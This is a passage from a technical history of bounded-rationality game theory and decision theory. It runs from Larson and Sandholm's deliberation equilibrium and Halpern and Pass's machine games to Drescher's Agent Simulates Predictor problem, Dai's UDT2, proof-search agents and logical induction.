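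Larson and Sandholm (2001), in *Bargaining with limited computation*, named the solution of such a game a deliberation equilibrium. A strategy in this equilibrium covers every choice of what to compute as well as the final offer and reply. At each point, an agent's remaining plan must be a best response to the other's strategy, given what it believes about the other's computation. Those beliefs must be consistent with the strategies.

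When the companies know in advance who will make the offer, the company receiving it should compute only on its own problem and accept anything at least as good as its fallback, whatever the proposer does. The proposer's decision depends on how predictable the algorithms are. If both companies know the deadline and exactly how good each solution will be after any number of steps, the proposer puts all its steps into one problem. Suppose that by the deadline it could reach a value of 10 on its own problem or 21 on the joint one, and that the other company will reach 8 on its own. The proposer then works only on the joint problem, offers 8 and keeps 13. If the joint solution would be worth only 17, the proposer would keep 9 after offering 8, so it works on its own problem instead.

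When progress is uncertain, the proposer may switch several times among all three problems as results come in. An unknown deadline makes planning even harder, because at each step the proposer must weigh the chance that bargaining will start immediately. Larson and Sandholm assign a known probability to each possible deadline, and the agents revise these probabilities after each step that passes without the deadline arriving. If the algorithms are predictable, the proposer has no reason to study the other's problem even when the deadline is unknown, because it already knows what the fallback will be at every date.

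Larson and Sandholm argue that when the companies do not know who will make the offer, some cases have no equilibrium without randomisation. In their two-step example, one company wants to allocate its steps as the other does, and the other wants to allocate them differently. However, the inequalities printed for that example in 2000 can all hold only if they are equalities, which would leave both companies indifferent, so the example is weak support for the claim. The 2001 article repeats the claim and adds that in some cases the only equilibrium outcome is inefficient, meaning that another outcome would be better for one agent and no worse for the other.

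Computing steps are limited but free in the 2000 model, and Larson and Sandholm left a charge per step to future work. Sandholm had already shown in 1996 how such a charge changes a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Normally a bidder should bid what the item is worth to them, whatever others do. Suppose a contract is equally likely to be worth 0 or 20 to a bidder, who can pay 2 to compute which. If the highest rival bid is 1, bidding 10 without computing earns 9 on average, and computing first earns 7.50. If the highest rival bid is 10, bidding 10 without computing earns 0 on average, and computing first earns 3. Whether to compute therefore depends on what others bid, so no single plan is best against every rival bid.

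Even here, the computing that agents do to work out how to deliberate is not counted against them, although when progress is uncertain, the time Larson and Sandholm's method takes can grow exponentially with the square of the number of steps.

The agents also cannot observe one another's computation. Each expects the other to follow its equilibrium strategy, but if one company secretly computes its own routes for an extra step, the other's offer stays the same. A larger automaton learns about its rival only from the rival's moves. Unlike Weak in the demand game, no player in these models can read another's computation, or foresee its result, and act on that before the computation is finished.

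## Games in which thinking has a price, 2008 to 2015

Larson and Sandholm's delivery companies had a limited number of computing steps, which were free. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, computer scientists at Cornell University, made a player's payoff depend on the cost of computing, so a player may stop thinking because more thought would not be worth its cost. They introduced the theory in *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008). *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) gave a fuller version, which the *Journal of Economic Theory* published in 2015.

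### Choosing a program

In a machine game, each player chooses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, where a player in an ordinary game would choose a strategy. The game then runs as follows:

1. A random draw gives each player i a type tᵢ, which is the player's private information. Everyone knows the probabilities of the draw.
2. Player i's machine Mᵢ takes tᵢ as input, may toss coins, and puts out an action aᵢ.
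3. A complexity function assigns a number cᵢ to the machine's run on that input.
4. Player i receives uᵢ(t, a, c), where t, a and c list the types, actions and complexities of all the players.

The complexity number can represent running time, memory, program length or the difficulty of finding the program. Rubinstein's count of states is a special case. A player's utility depends on everyone's complexity, so the model covers a player who only wants a faster machine than the rival's.

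Let Uᵢ be the average of uᵢ over the draw of types and the coin tosses. A set of machines, one for each player, is an equilibrium if for every player i and every machine M′ that i could have chosen,

Uᵢ(Mᵢ, M₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(M′, M₋ᵢ),

where M₋ᵢ stands for the other players' machines. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching. Halpern and Pass point out that if changing programs itself costs a little more than ε, an ε-equilibrium becomes an exact one.

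The model leaves out two kinds of thinking. It assumes that players already know the complexity of each machine on each input, and it doesn't count the computation needed to find the best machine. Halpern and Pass defend these assumptions for players with long experience of the game. They also sketch a way to include this thinking, in which a player starts with a few programs it understands, and one of these "thinks" by producing more programs or better estimates.

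### Is this number prime?

A player receives a random odd number between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹, which has 31 digits, and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A right answer earns 2, a wrong one loses 1,000, and declining earns 1. The player also loses 2 if their program takes 2 or more units of time. Printing a fixed answer takes 1 unit, and testing a number of this size takes more than 2.

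- Testing the number and answering correctly earns 2 − 2 = 0.
- Always printing "not prime" loses about 27 on average, because roughly one in 35 odd numbers of this size is prime.
- Declining earns 1.

The best machine declines every time. If computing were free, the best machine would test the number, however long, and earn 2.

The answer changes if the player may choose a different machine for each number. If the number is prime, the best machine prints "prime" and stops, earning 2 with no deduction for computation, even though the player may have no way of knowing that this machine is best. In an ordinary game, a strategy that is best on average is also best for each type that can occur, because a player can improve it for one type without changing it for the others. That fails here because a machine needs time even to check which number was drawn. Halpern and Pass therefore compare machines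 before the draw, so the player chooses one machine for all the numbers.

### Rock-paper-scissors with a fee for randomising

In rock-paper-scissors the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1 and a tie gives 0 to both. In the ordinary game's only equilibrium, each player chooses each move with probability one third. Halpern and Pass subtract 1 from a player's payoff for using a program that always makes the same move and 2 for using one that randomises. The game then has no equilibrium.

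If one player randomises, the average result cannot be better than that of the best single move in the mix, and a program that always makes that move costs 1 less. The player would therefore switch, so neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both make fixed moves, at least one of them is not winning and can switch to the move that beats the other's.

The same proof works for any extra charge, however small. Rubinstein's players dropped a threat they never had to carry out, and these players similarly drop randomizing, a protection their rival isn't trying to get around. If the extra charge is only 0.01, however, playing each move a third of the time is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.01. The lack of an exact equilibrium then matters in practice only if players would change programs for so small a gain.

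Suppose instead that randomising carries no separate penalty, and that only steps after the first 10,000 reduce a player's payoff. A program can toss a coin twice and play rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, and scissors on tails then heads, starting again on two tails. This plays each move with probability exactly one third, but there is no limit on how long it might take. Any program that stops after at most T tosses gives each move a probability of the form k/2ᵀ, which is never one third, so again there is no exact equilibrium.

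Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists when randomising adds no computing cost. They assume finitely many types, finitely many deterministic programs, and probabilities and payoffs that a machine can compute. A player may toss coins to choose among the programs, and only the computing cost of the chosen program is deducted from the player's payoff. Each program is then a move in an ordinary finite game whose payoffs already include the computing costs. By Nash's theorem, this game has an equilibrium, possibly a randomised one, and the rest of the proof shows that a machine can produce the required probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, both players then play each move a third of the time, each with a computing cost of 1.

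Coin tosses may never be free. Halpern and Pass appeal to Robert Aumann's interpretation of randomised equilibrium, in which each player uses a fixed program and the probabilities describe what the others expect. Under this interpretation no player tosses coins, so there is no cost to count.

Deducting the effort of prediction from a player's payoff can also sustain an equilibrium. In their tennis example, a server uses a program that needs little computation to stretch a few random digits into a long sequence of lefts and rights. Suppose a receiver who works hard at prediction could guess right 51 per cent of the time, winning 1 for each right guess and losing 1 for each wrong one. The expected gain over 100 serves is 2. If the deduction for that work is more than 2, the receiver does not try to predict, and the server has no reason to randomise better. Unlike the rival in Ben-Porath's matching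 pennies, whose machine was too small to predict well, this receiver could run a good enough program but would lose by doing so.

### Forgetting which round it is

For the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Halpern and Pass use harsher payoffs than those in the earlier table. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each −3, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets −5. The game lasts N rounds, and payoffs in round m are multiplied by δᵐ, where δ is between 0.5 and 1. A machine that uses memory has α subtracted from its payoff. Every machine receives the other player's previous move as input, so tit-for-tat can copy that move without using memory.

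Without a penalty for counting rounds, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2δᴺ. A machine must count the rounds to do this, which reduces its payoff by α. With δ = 0.95 and 100 rounds, cooperating throughout is worth about 57 and defecting at the end adds slightly less than 0.012, so a penalty of 0.012 is enough to remove the incentive to defect.

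A machine without memory cannot tell the last round from the one before. If there is some chance that it will first defect in round 100, there is at least as great a chance that it will defect earlier. An earlier defection gains 2 and then loses at least 6 in the next round, so the expected loss is larger than the gain when δ is above one half. Tit-for-tat on both sides is therefore an equilibrium whenever N is more than 2 and α is at least 2δᴺ. In a game of only ten rounds, α would have to be at least about 1.2.

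Unlike Rubinstein's players, a player here doesn't reduce its computation penalty by dropping the threat to punish, because a machine that always cooperates has the same penalty as tit-for-tat. Whether penalizing computation helps cooperation therefore depends on whether the penalty applies to counting the rounds or to keeping the means to punish.

The freedom to choose how much computation lowers a player's payoff is also the explanation's main weakness. Halpern and Pass concede that one can make any computable strategies an equilibrium by penalizing all the others heavily enough. They propose using only simple, plausible penalties and testing them. For example, if people cooperate because keeping track of the rounds is hard, showing them how many rounds are left should change how they play.

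### What a computation is worth

In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), Halpern and Pass applied the framework to someone who decides alone. In one example, a secret worth $1,000,000 lies in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits, and the person has time to try 2²⁰ combinations, about a million. The chance of opening the safe is one in 2²⁰, so the attempt is worth about 95 cents. If someone reveals the first 20 digits, the person can try all 2²⁰ remaining combinations and is sure to open the safe.

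The ordinary way of valuing information gives those 20 digits a value of nothing, because they say nothing about the secret itself. Halpern and Pass value them by how much they improve the best program the decision maker can run. Let q be the fact learned and let u(M) be the payoff from program M after its computing cost. The value of computational information is then

E over q of [ max over M of E(u(M) | q) ] − max over M of E(u(M)).

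(If there are infinitely many programs and none is best, the value they approach replaces the maximum.) Good's theorem compares the same two quantities for acts instead of programs. Learning the fact therefore cannot have negative value for a lone decision maker who may pick a program afterward.

The framework needs probabilities for mathematical claims in order to state how likely a program is to be right. Halpern and Pass get them by allowing impossible states, such as one in which a prime number counts as composite. An agent that hasn't tested a number can then give some probability to each answer, which the textbook rules of probability forbid. Halpern and Pass take these probabilities as given, though they acknowledge that working them out would take computation. They leave open what would count as the best choice if that computation were also counted against the agent.

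One of their applications is a rule for when to stop. A person must guess which of two equally likely possibilities is true, and earns 1 for a correct guess. Each available signal points to the truth 70 per cent of the time, and reading one costs 0.02. If the person must fix the number of signals in advance, the results are:

| Signals read | Chance of a correct guess | Average payoff after reading costs |
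|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.680 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.724 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.737 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.734 |

A person whose best choice is to use five signals will ignore the sixth, whatever it would have shown. Halpern and Pass use such examples to explain why people give too much weight to first impressions, as does *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013).

They also put a value on conversation. Someone guessing a number between 1 and 100 for a prize of 100 has an expected payoff of 1 without help and 100 after asking seven yes-or-no questions, so the conversation is worth 99. If the informant will answer only after the person factors the product of two large primes, the conversation may be worth nothing, because the factoring would cost more than the prize.

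### Limits, races and empty threats

A game may have no Nash equilibrium when players' computation is limited, as well as when computation reduces their payoffs. Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2015), in *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, describe a game in which each player has a fixed number of steps, say ten. The players first play matching pennies, then print as many characters as they can, and whoever prints more wins a bonus. Choosing a fixed side of the coin takes one step, which leaves nine for printing. Choosing at random takes at least one step more. If either player prints fewer than nine characters, at least one of them can do better by choosing a fixed side and printing nine. But if both print nine, neither has randomised, and the loser at matching pennies could do better by choosing the other side.

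Their other game is a race. It comes in ever larger versions, numbered n, with about log n puzzles in version n. Solving puzzle i by trying every possibility takes about nⁱ steps, and the player who solves more puzzles wins. Each player may use any polynomial-time program, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵⁰. Whatever programs the two players have chosen, one of them can win by switching to a slower program that solves another puzzle, so there is never a best reply or an equilibrium. With unlimited computing, both players would solve every puzzle and tie. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute and very hard to reverse, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

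A best response can also exist without being computable. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) gives exact conditions under which an equilibrium of a repeated game contains a computable strategy that has no computable best response.

A threat can work because its target has limited computing power. In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) study repeated games with at least three players, in which the others punish anyone who departs from an agreed sequence of moves. The harshest punishment may require the punishers to coordinate random moves that the victim cannot predict. They can do this in full view of the victim by using their moves to exchange an encrypted random number, from which each generates the same sequence. A victim limited to polynomial time cannot break the code, but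 one with unlimited computing power could read the message and predict every move.

Punishing a defector forever may also hurt the punishers. If it does, the threat is empty, because they would rather forgive once someone has defected. Halpern and colleagues therefore shorten the punishment, after which everyone returns to the agreed sequence. They require that after any sequence of moves, and whatever the machines hold in memory, no player can gain more than a small ε by switching to another polynomial-time program.

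Encryption complicates this requirement much as the prime number did. For every public key, some program already contains the matching secret key, even if nobody can find that program efficiently. Once the public key is published, a player would gain by switching to that program. The solution is to change keys often enough that a player gains little from knowing any one secret key. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) develops related definitions for games with several moves and polynomial-time players, and Halpern and Pass's *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2019) does the same for machine games with several moves.

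### The price of thinking and the response to it

Deliberation can have negative value for two reasons. It may take more effort than the answer is worth, as testing the 31-digit number does. Even when it takes no effort, it can hurt the player because an opponent responds to what the player will work out.

The duopoly used earlier shows the effect of the response. Suppose that firm A lets a program set its output and can't change the program afterwards. Firm B must choose its own output before observing A's, but it has a copy of the program, and A knows this. If computing is free, B runs the copy, learns that A will produce a units, and produces (12 − a)/2. B is then in the same position as a follower who sees A's output, although it has made no new observation. A therefore installs a program whose output is 6. The table adds a case in which running the copy costs B 0.10.

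| B's ability to run A's program | A produces | B produces | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B cannot run it | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| B can run it free | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| B can run it for 0.10 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |

B loses as much from being able to compute for free as it did from being able to see, and again the whole loss comes from A's response.

A small price for running the copy removes the loss, just as a small fee for observing the leader does. For any chance that B will run the copy, A has a single best output, so B can predict it from the payoffs alone and won't spend 0.10 to confirm it. A would earn 2 more if B could compute for free, so A has a reason to write a program that anyone can understand at a glance.

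When the only harm from computing is that it lowers the player's payoff, being able to compute does no harm by itself. A lone player who is able to test the 31-digit number can choose not to. When the harm comes from an opponent's response, the ability to compute is enough to cause it. This harm also depends on what the opponent believes. B would lose nothing by being able to run the program if A believed that it could not, whereas a test that lowers the payoff by 2 does so whether or not anyone knows about it.

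An agent that decides alone can stop computing when the next step would cost more than its expected return. B does badly by following this rule when computing is free. Once A has installed its program, running the copy raises B's profit from 8 to 9, so B would run it under the rule. To earn 16, B would have to make a commitment before A chooses a program, for instance not to run the copy, and A would have to know about the commitment.

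## Agents that think longer than their predictor, 2009 to 2011

Firm B would earn more if it could keep itself from running A's program. In April 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem, usually called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which an updateless agent has the same trouble. Drescher belonged to the decision theory workshop, a private mailing list where Dai, Nesov and a few others discussed UDT. He distilled the problem from Prisoner's Dilemma cases that Dai and others had raised.

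### Running the predictor

Drescher's predictor has too little computing time to run the agent's program, but it knows which decision theory the agent follows and how much computing power the agent has. The agent follows UDT and has enough time to run the predictor's program from start to finish. The boxes are the same as in the original problem.

Let p₁ be the probability the agent gives to the opaque box being full if it takes only that box, and p₂ the probability it gives to the box being full if it takes both. Taking one box is worth p₁ × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p₂ × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The agent therefore takes one box if p₁ exceeds p₂ by more than 0.001. An agent that has not run the predictor may think that the forecast almost certainly matches its choice, which puts the two probabilities far apart. But Drescher's agent has time to go further:

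1. It runs the predictor's program and learns whether the opaque box is full.
2. This is now a certainty for the agent. A fact with probability 1 keeps that probability whatever else the agent supposes, so p₁ and p₂ are either both 1 or both 0.
3. Taking both boxes then looks better by $1,000, and the agent takes both.
4. The predictor can work out steps 1 to 3 without running the agent, because the agent takes both boxes whichever result it finds. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.

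The agent gets $1,000. It would have got $1 million if it had been the kind of agent that takes one box without running anything, and the predictor had known this.

The problem is consistent, although some readers on LessWrong thought it contradicted itself because the forecast depends on the agent's choice in step 4 but not in step 2. The agent takes both boxes, and the predictor forecasts that. The agent's belief that it would get nothing by taking one box looks odd. A causal decision theorist can accept that belief, but it is awkward for supporters of UDT, which takes one box in the ordinary problem.

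Other readers asked why the agent doesn't just decide not to run the predictor. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, agreed that a human could win this way. But he wanted a general theory from which the right choice would follow, and the versions of UDT available in 2010 had no rule for when to stop thinking. UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 both let M use any computation to estimate the consequences of an option, so a thorough M will run the predictor. An agent that ran the predictor and ignored the result would still win, but a rule that takes the option with the highest expected utility cannot ignore a fact that M has already established.

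### Problems in which the output is not enough

Nesov wanted to treat the predictor as responding to the agent's strategy (what the agent would do on each input) rather than its source code. Dai replied on 12 April 2010 that this doesn't seem possible in general, and described two problems on which he thought UDT did badly. He later republished the reply in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, Omega runs an exact simulation of the agent for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and predicts one-boxing only if the simulation has answered "one box" by then. The agent has 10²⁰⁰ steps to make the real decision, with no penalty for using them.

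| The agent's answer | Opaque box | The agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| One box, within 10¹⁰⁰ steps | Full | $1,000,000 |
| One box, after more than 10¹⁰⁰ steps | Empty | $0 |
| Both boxes, at any time | Empty | $1,000 |

Two agents with the same strategy, "take one box", can end up a million dollars apart because one took longer to reach it. An agent that keeps computing to make sure of its answer has already lost the million by the time it finishes. The extra steps themselves carry no penalty that would make it stop in time. Halpern and Pass's machine games could represent the deadline, because payoffs in those games can depend on running time.

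In Dai's other problem, the agent does better by taking longer to decide. Omega shows the agent a million boxes and lets it take one. Omega has already used 10¹⁰⁰ steps, and whatever shortcuts it could find, to predict the choice, and has put $1 million in every box except the one it expects the agent to take. The agent has 10¹⁰⁰ + 10⁵⁰ steps and no copy of Omega's program.

Suppose the agent has no coin to toss. If it picks a box by a quick rule, Omega can run the same rule and leave that box empty. The agent does better to take a number, scramble it repeatedly, with each step using the previous result, and let the last digits of the final number pick the box. If no shortcut exists, Omega runs out of time before the scrambling ends and can only guess. The guess is right one time in a million, so the agent wins $999,999 on average.

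Because the boxes are identical, all that matters is how hard the agent's choice is to predict. Dai concluded that many properties of a computation besides its final output might affect the agent's environment, and that a decision theory has to take them into account. He was unsure whether UDT fails on both problems for the same reason it fails on Drescher's. The agent seems to think for too long in Drescher's problem and in the one with the deadline, but he acknowledged that this similarity might be superficial.

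### Simulating a rival by accident

Dai had described a similar difficulty in the Prisoner's Dilemma in 2009, and in January 2011 he named it the "unintentional simulation" problem. In it, two agents, A and B, both follow UDT and play the game once. Each knows that A must decide within 10¹⁰⁰ steps and that B has 3^^^3 steps, a tower of exponents with more than seven trillion threes.

Since the agents use the same decision theory, B may begin by thinking that A's choice will match its own. In the payoffs used earlier, cooperating then gives B about 3 and defecting about 1. But UDT requires B to work out the logical consequences of each choice. This takes a very long search through proofs, which is likely to include a complete simulation of A even though B isn't trying to find out A's move. Once B knows the move, it can no longer infer anything about A's choice from its own. Defecting then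 gives B a higher payoff whatever A's move is, so B defects. A can foresee this without simulating B, so A defects too and both get 1.

In 2009 Dai traced the problem to M, which decides whether to simulate the rival. UDT treats M as a black box, so the agent never weighs that decision. In their discussion, Yudkowsky held that more computing power should not harm a rational agent, and he did not see why agents should compete to use less of it. Banning the simulation of rivals would not be a good answer. Dai pointed out that in rock-paper-scissors, for example, simulating the other player is clearly right.

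### UDT2 and the program K

Dai's proposal began with what A should have done. Instead of settling on a move, A should have turned itself into a program K, which does the following:

*Simulate the original agents A and B. Cooperate if both of them turn into K within a certain number of steps, and otherwise defect.*

A program can contain a complete description of itself, so K can check whether another program has become K. If B now simulates A, it proves that A becomes K. It can then easily work out what its own options lead to:

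- If B becomes K before the limit runs out, both agents cooperate and B gets 3.
- If B does not, A defects, and B gets at most 1.

B therefore becomes K. When Strong simulated Weak in the demand game, it found that Weak's demand was fixed at $9, so it could only adapt. B finds that the other agent's move still depends on what B does, so knowing that move gives B no reason to defect.

The limit must be short enough for A, which has only 10¹⁰⁰ steps, to carry out the simulation. B has to commit within the same limit, after using a tiny fraction of its steps. B's many extra steps give it no advantage in this game, but they no longer prevent it from cooperating.

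Neither UDT 1.0 nor UDT 1.1 chooses among programs like K. Dai wanted a theory that would arrive at K by itself, and he made two changes. The agent now chooses among the programs it could turn itself into, and it takes account of the consequences of how long it spends choosing. He thought that both changes were needed anyway, because an agent should be able to improve itself and to economise on computation. He called the result UDT2. For an agent S that has received input X, it works roughly like this:

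1. M runs continuously and refines its probabilities for logical facts.
2. The agent interrupts M at intervals. Let t be the time at which the current interruption ends.
3. For each program T, the agent asks M what would follow if S, on input X, became T at time t. If Mₜ stands for M's beliefs during this interruption, the value of T is

   EU(T) = Σ Mₜ(S becomes T at time t, E) × U(E), summed over all E.

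4. The agent becomes the program with the highest value and returns that program's output on X.

One of the programs is "let M run for another period and then ask again", so the agent compares thinking longer with every way of stopping now, and continues only if M predicts a better outcome from doing so.

Suppose an agent in Drescher's problem reaches its first interruption before M has run the predictor, and that by M's estimate the predictor will foresee an agent that settles on one box now. Becoming the program "take one box" is then worth nearly $1,000,000. Thinking further would lead the agent to run the predictor and take both boxes, which is worth about $1,000, so the agent stops thinking. By similar reasoning, it would answer in time in the deadline problem and become a long scrambling program in the million-box problem. Dai wrote that he thought UDT2 solved all three problems, but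 he left out the details.

Dai explained how UDT2 handles the two copies that receive the inputs 1 and 2 and earn money only if their answers differ. Each copy can become the program "answer A if the input is 1, otherwise answer B". This works if M assigns a high probability to one copy becoming that program given that the other does. UDT2 thus gets the same result as UDT 1.1 without a built-in instruction to ignore the input until the end, so Dai thought it might be a better starting point for work on bargaining.

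### What UDT2 leaves open

Dai said that it was not entirely clear how to formulate UDT2 more precisely. M was already a placeholder in UDT 1.0, and it has to do more in UDT2. At every interruption, M must value all of the infinitely many possible programs. It must also judge what would happen if S became a certain program at a certain time, even if S never will.

K itself depends on this judgement. Dai called it plausible that A would choose K, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this, or that A and B will pick the same version. If A's version allows a million steps and B's allows two million, they are different programs, so each simulates the other agent, finds that it has become a different program from its own, and defects.

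The timing of the first interruption also matters. If it comes very early, M's beliefs are crude, and the agent may permanently turn into a program that a little more thought would have ruled out. If it comes late, M may already have run the predictor, and then a UDT2 agent takes both boxes, as a UDT 1.0 agent would. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* concludes that UDT2 can work well only if M's early beliefs at least reflect how poor they are, so that the agent knows when to wait. But an agent that waits will choose next time with updated beliefs, which UDT was meant to avoid. When Dai republished the proposal, he wrote that he was not very happy with it. Policy selection, a closely related proposal from later in the decade, has the agent choose its policy after a short computation of fixed length.

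### Proofs in place of M

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), Slepnev replaced M with a definite procedure, a search for proofs. The agent is a program A(), and the world is a program U() that contains the agent and returns its payoff. The agent goes through proofs up to some maximum length, looking for statements of the form "A() = a implies U() = u", and takes the action for which it has proved the highest payoff.

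Newcomb's problem can also be a program. If 1 stands for taking one box and 2 for taking both, and P() is the predictor's program, a version in Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) comes to this:

U() = (0 if P() = 2, otherwise 1,000,000) + (1,000 if A() = 2, otherwise 0).

The agent's choice appears explicitly in the second bracket, and it also affects the first if the value of P() follows from that of A(). Nesov warned against giving more weight to the explicit dependence, because both matter equally to the payoff. If the predictor runs the agent, there is a short proof that A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000 and that A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000. An agent that finds this proof takes one box.

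In Drescher's problem the predictor cannot run the agent, so the outcome depends on what each side can prove. Slepnev posted a formal version in May 2011, in which the agent has more computing power and the predictor has stronger axioms. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) gives a similar case and one in which the agent does well. It uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that everything PA proves is true.

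In both cases the predictor fills the box if it proves that the agent will take one box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then to $1,000,000, then to $1,000, then to $0. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

| Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC proofs up to length N | All PA proofs | One box | $1,000,000 |
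| All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length N | Both boxes | $1,000 |

When the agent uses ZFC, its proof search has a limit, so its program must stop. PA can then prove what the agent does by writing out the whole run. ZFC can also prove that PA never proves a false answer. Together, these facts give a short proof in ZFC that the agent takes one box exactly when PA proves that it does, which is exactly when the predictor fills the box. The agent can therefore prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and taking both leads to $1,000. It cannot find a proof that some action leads to $1,001,000, because it would then take that action and get a different sum, which would make ZFC inconsistent. So it takes one box, and the box is full.

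When the agent uses PA, it is the predictor's search that has a limit. PA can now write out the predictor's whole run, so the agent proves whether the box is full. If it is full, the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, which is the first thing it looks for. If it is empty, the best the agent can prove is that taking both leads to $1,000. Either way it takes both. ZFC has a short proof of this general fact that doesn't spell out the run, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty. (An endless search for $1,001,000 would keep the agent from ever looking for anything else, so on a real machine "all PA proofs" has to mean a limit far above N.)

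This second result is Drescher's argument with proofs in place of probabilities. It shows that a predictor with much less computing time can reliably predict what a more powerful agent will do. In the case where the agent succeeds, the predictor does the longer search, so that case does not solve Drescher's problem.

A commenter on the 2015 post noted that the losing agent's axioms do not prove the predictor's axioms consistent, so one could argue that the agent is right to take both boxes. Adding an axiom to the agent stating that the predictor's axioms are consistent would not fix this. The predictor's axioms already prove the agent's consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, two systems of this kind that each prove the other consistent are both inconsistent. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent can prove that taking one box would yield $0, but not that it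 would yield $1,000,000.

Proofs about actions the agent doesn't take can also mislead it. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes a world that pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. The agent takes an action if another program, Q, gives it a proof that no other action pays more. Q looks for a proof of X, the statement that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 5, and if it takes any other action, it gets at most 5. If X has a proof, the agent takes action 1 and gets 5. Both halves of X are then true, the second because the agent took no other action. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", it can prove X itself. So the proof exists, and the agent gets 5 instead of 10. Agents that look for the highest payoff first, like those in the table, would avoid this by finding the proof that another action pays 10.

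Searching for proofs in a better order does not help in Drescher's problem. Slepnev had explained why in 2010, when readers asked whether UDT would take one box anyway. He answered that a proof-searching agent cannot prove that taking one box leads the predictor to forecast it, because the agent cannot know that it will use only a small part of its computing time. He thought a different implementation might fix this.

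## Choosing a policy early and acting late, 2016 to 2017

Dai's versions of UDT all need M, a source of probabilities for facts that the agent has not yet computed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) provided the best-developed candidate. The decision theorist Abram Demski used it to write a definite algorithm for an agent that thinks briefly, chooses a policy, and then thinks for much longer before it acts.

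### A market in mathematical sentences

Imagine a stock market in which every sentence of arithmetic has its own share. A share in "the millionth digit of pi is a 7" pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents amounts to a probability of 10 per cent. P_n(φ) is the price of sentence φ on day n. A "day" is a stage of the computation, and later days allow more computing. The market has two other parts:

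- A theorem prover adds to a list of theorems each day. For example, the list on day n might hold every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
- Traders are programs that read the prices so far and order shares to buy or sell. The time a trader takes to produce its order for day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

Because some sentences are not yet settled, we value a trader's holdings each day under every assignment of true or false to sentences that fits the theorems listed so far and the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

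Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" always stays at 50 cents, and the prover lists the sentence on day 30. A trader who buys one share a day has spent $14.50 by day 29 and could still lose it all. From day 30 on, each share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If a sentence and its negation together cost 90 cents, a trader who buys both is certain to get $1 back.

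A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that one exists for any theorem prover of this kind. The main obstacle is a sentence about its own price, such as "on day n this sentence costs less than 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, a share is worth $1 and everyone should buy, but if it is 50 cents or more, the share is worth nothing and everyone should sell. The proof therefore requires each trader's orders to change smoothly with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another then does neither at some price in between. The algorithm gives each trader a budget, combines the traders into one large trader, and searches every day for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing.

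When prices resist exploitation, the price of each sentence settles to a limit, and these limits obey the rules of probability. Prices can also become accurate long before a proof arrives, which is more useful to an agent with limited time. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes far longer than n days to run on input n. The claim "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down for each n. In a logical inductor, its price on day n approaches $1 as n grows, although the prover confirms it much later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them. If no efficient method can predict distant digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents until the digit becomes known.

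The same method applies to a rival's program. An agent with a logical inductor can assign a reasonable probability to the rival's move well before it has time to run the program.

### What the prices on one day are worth

These results describe what happens as n grows, and do not give a day by which prices must be good. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero, it is still a logical inductor, because bad prices on finitely many days never give a trader unlimited profit.

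We also cannot calculate a date in advance. Suppose a program could compute, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. We could then test any sentence for provability by searching in parallel for a proof and for a price that is still too low after its deadline. One search must succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. But no program can decide provability for every sentence of arithmetic, so no program can compute the deadlines.

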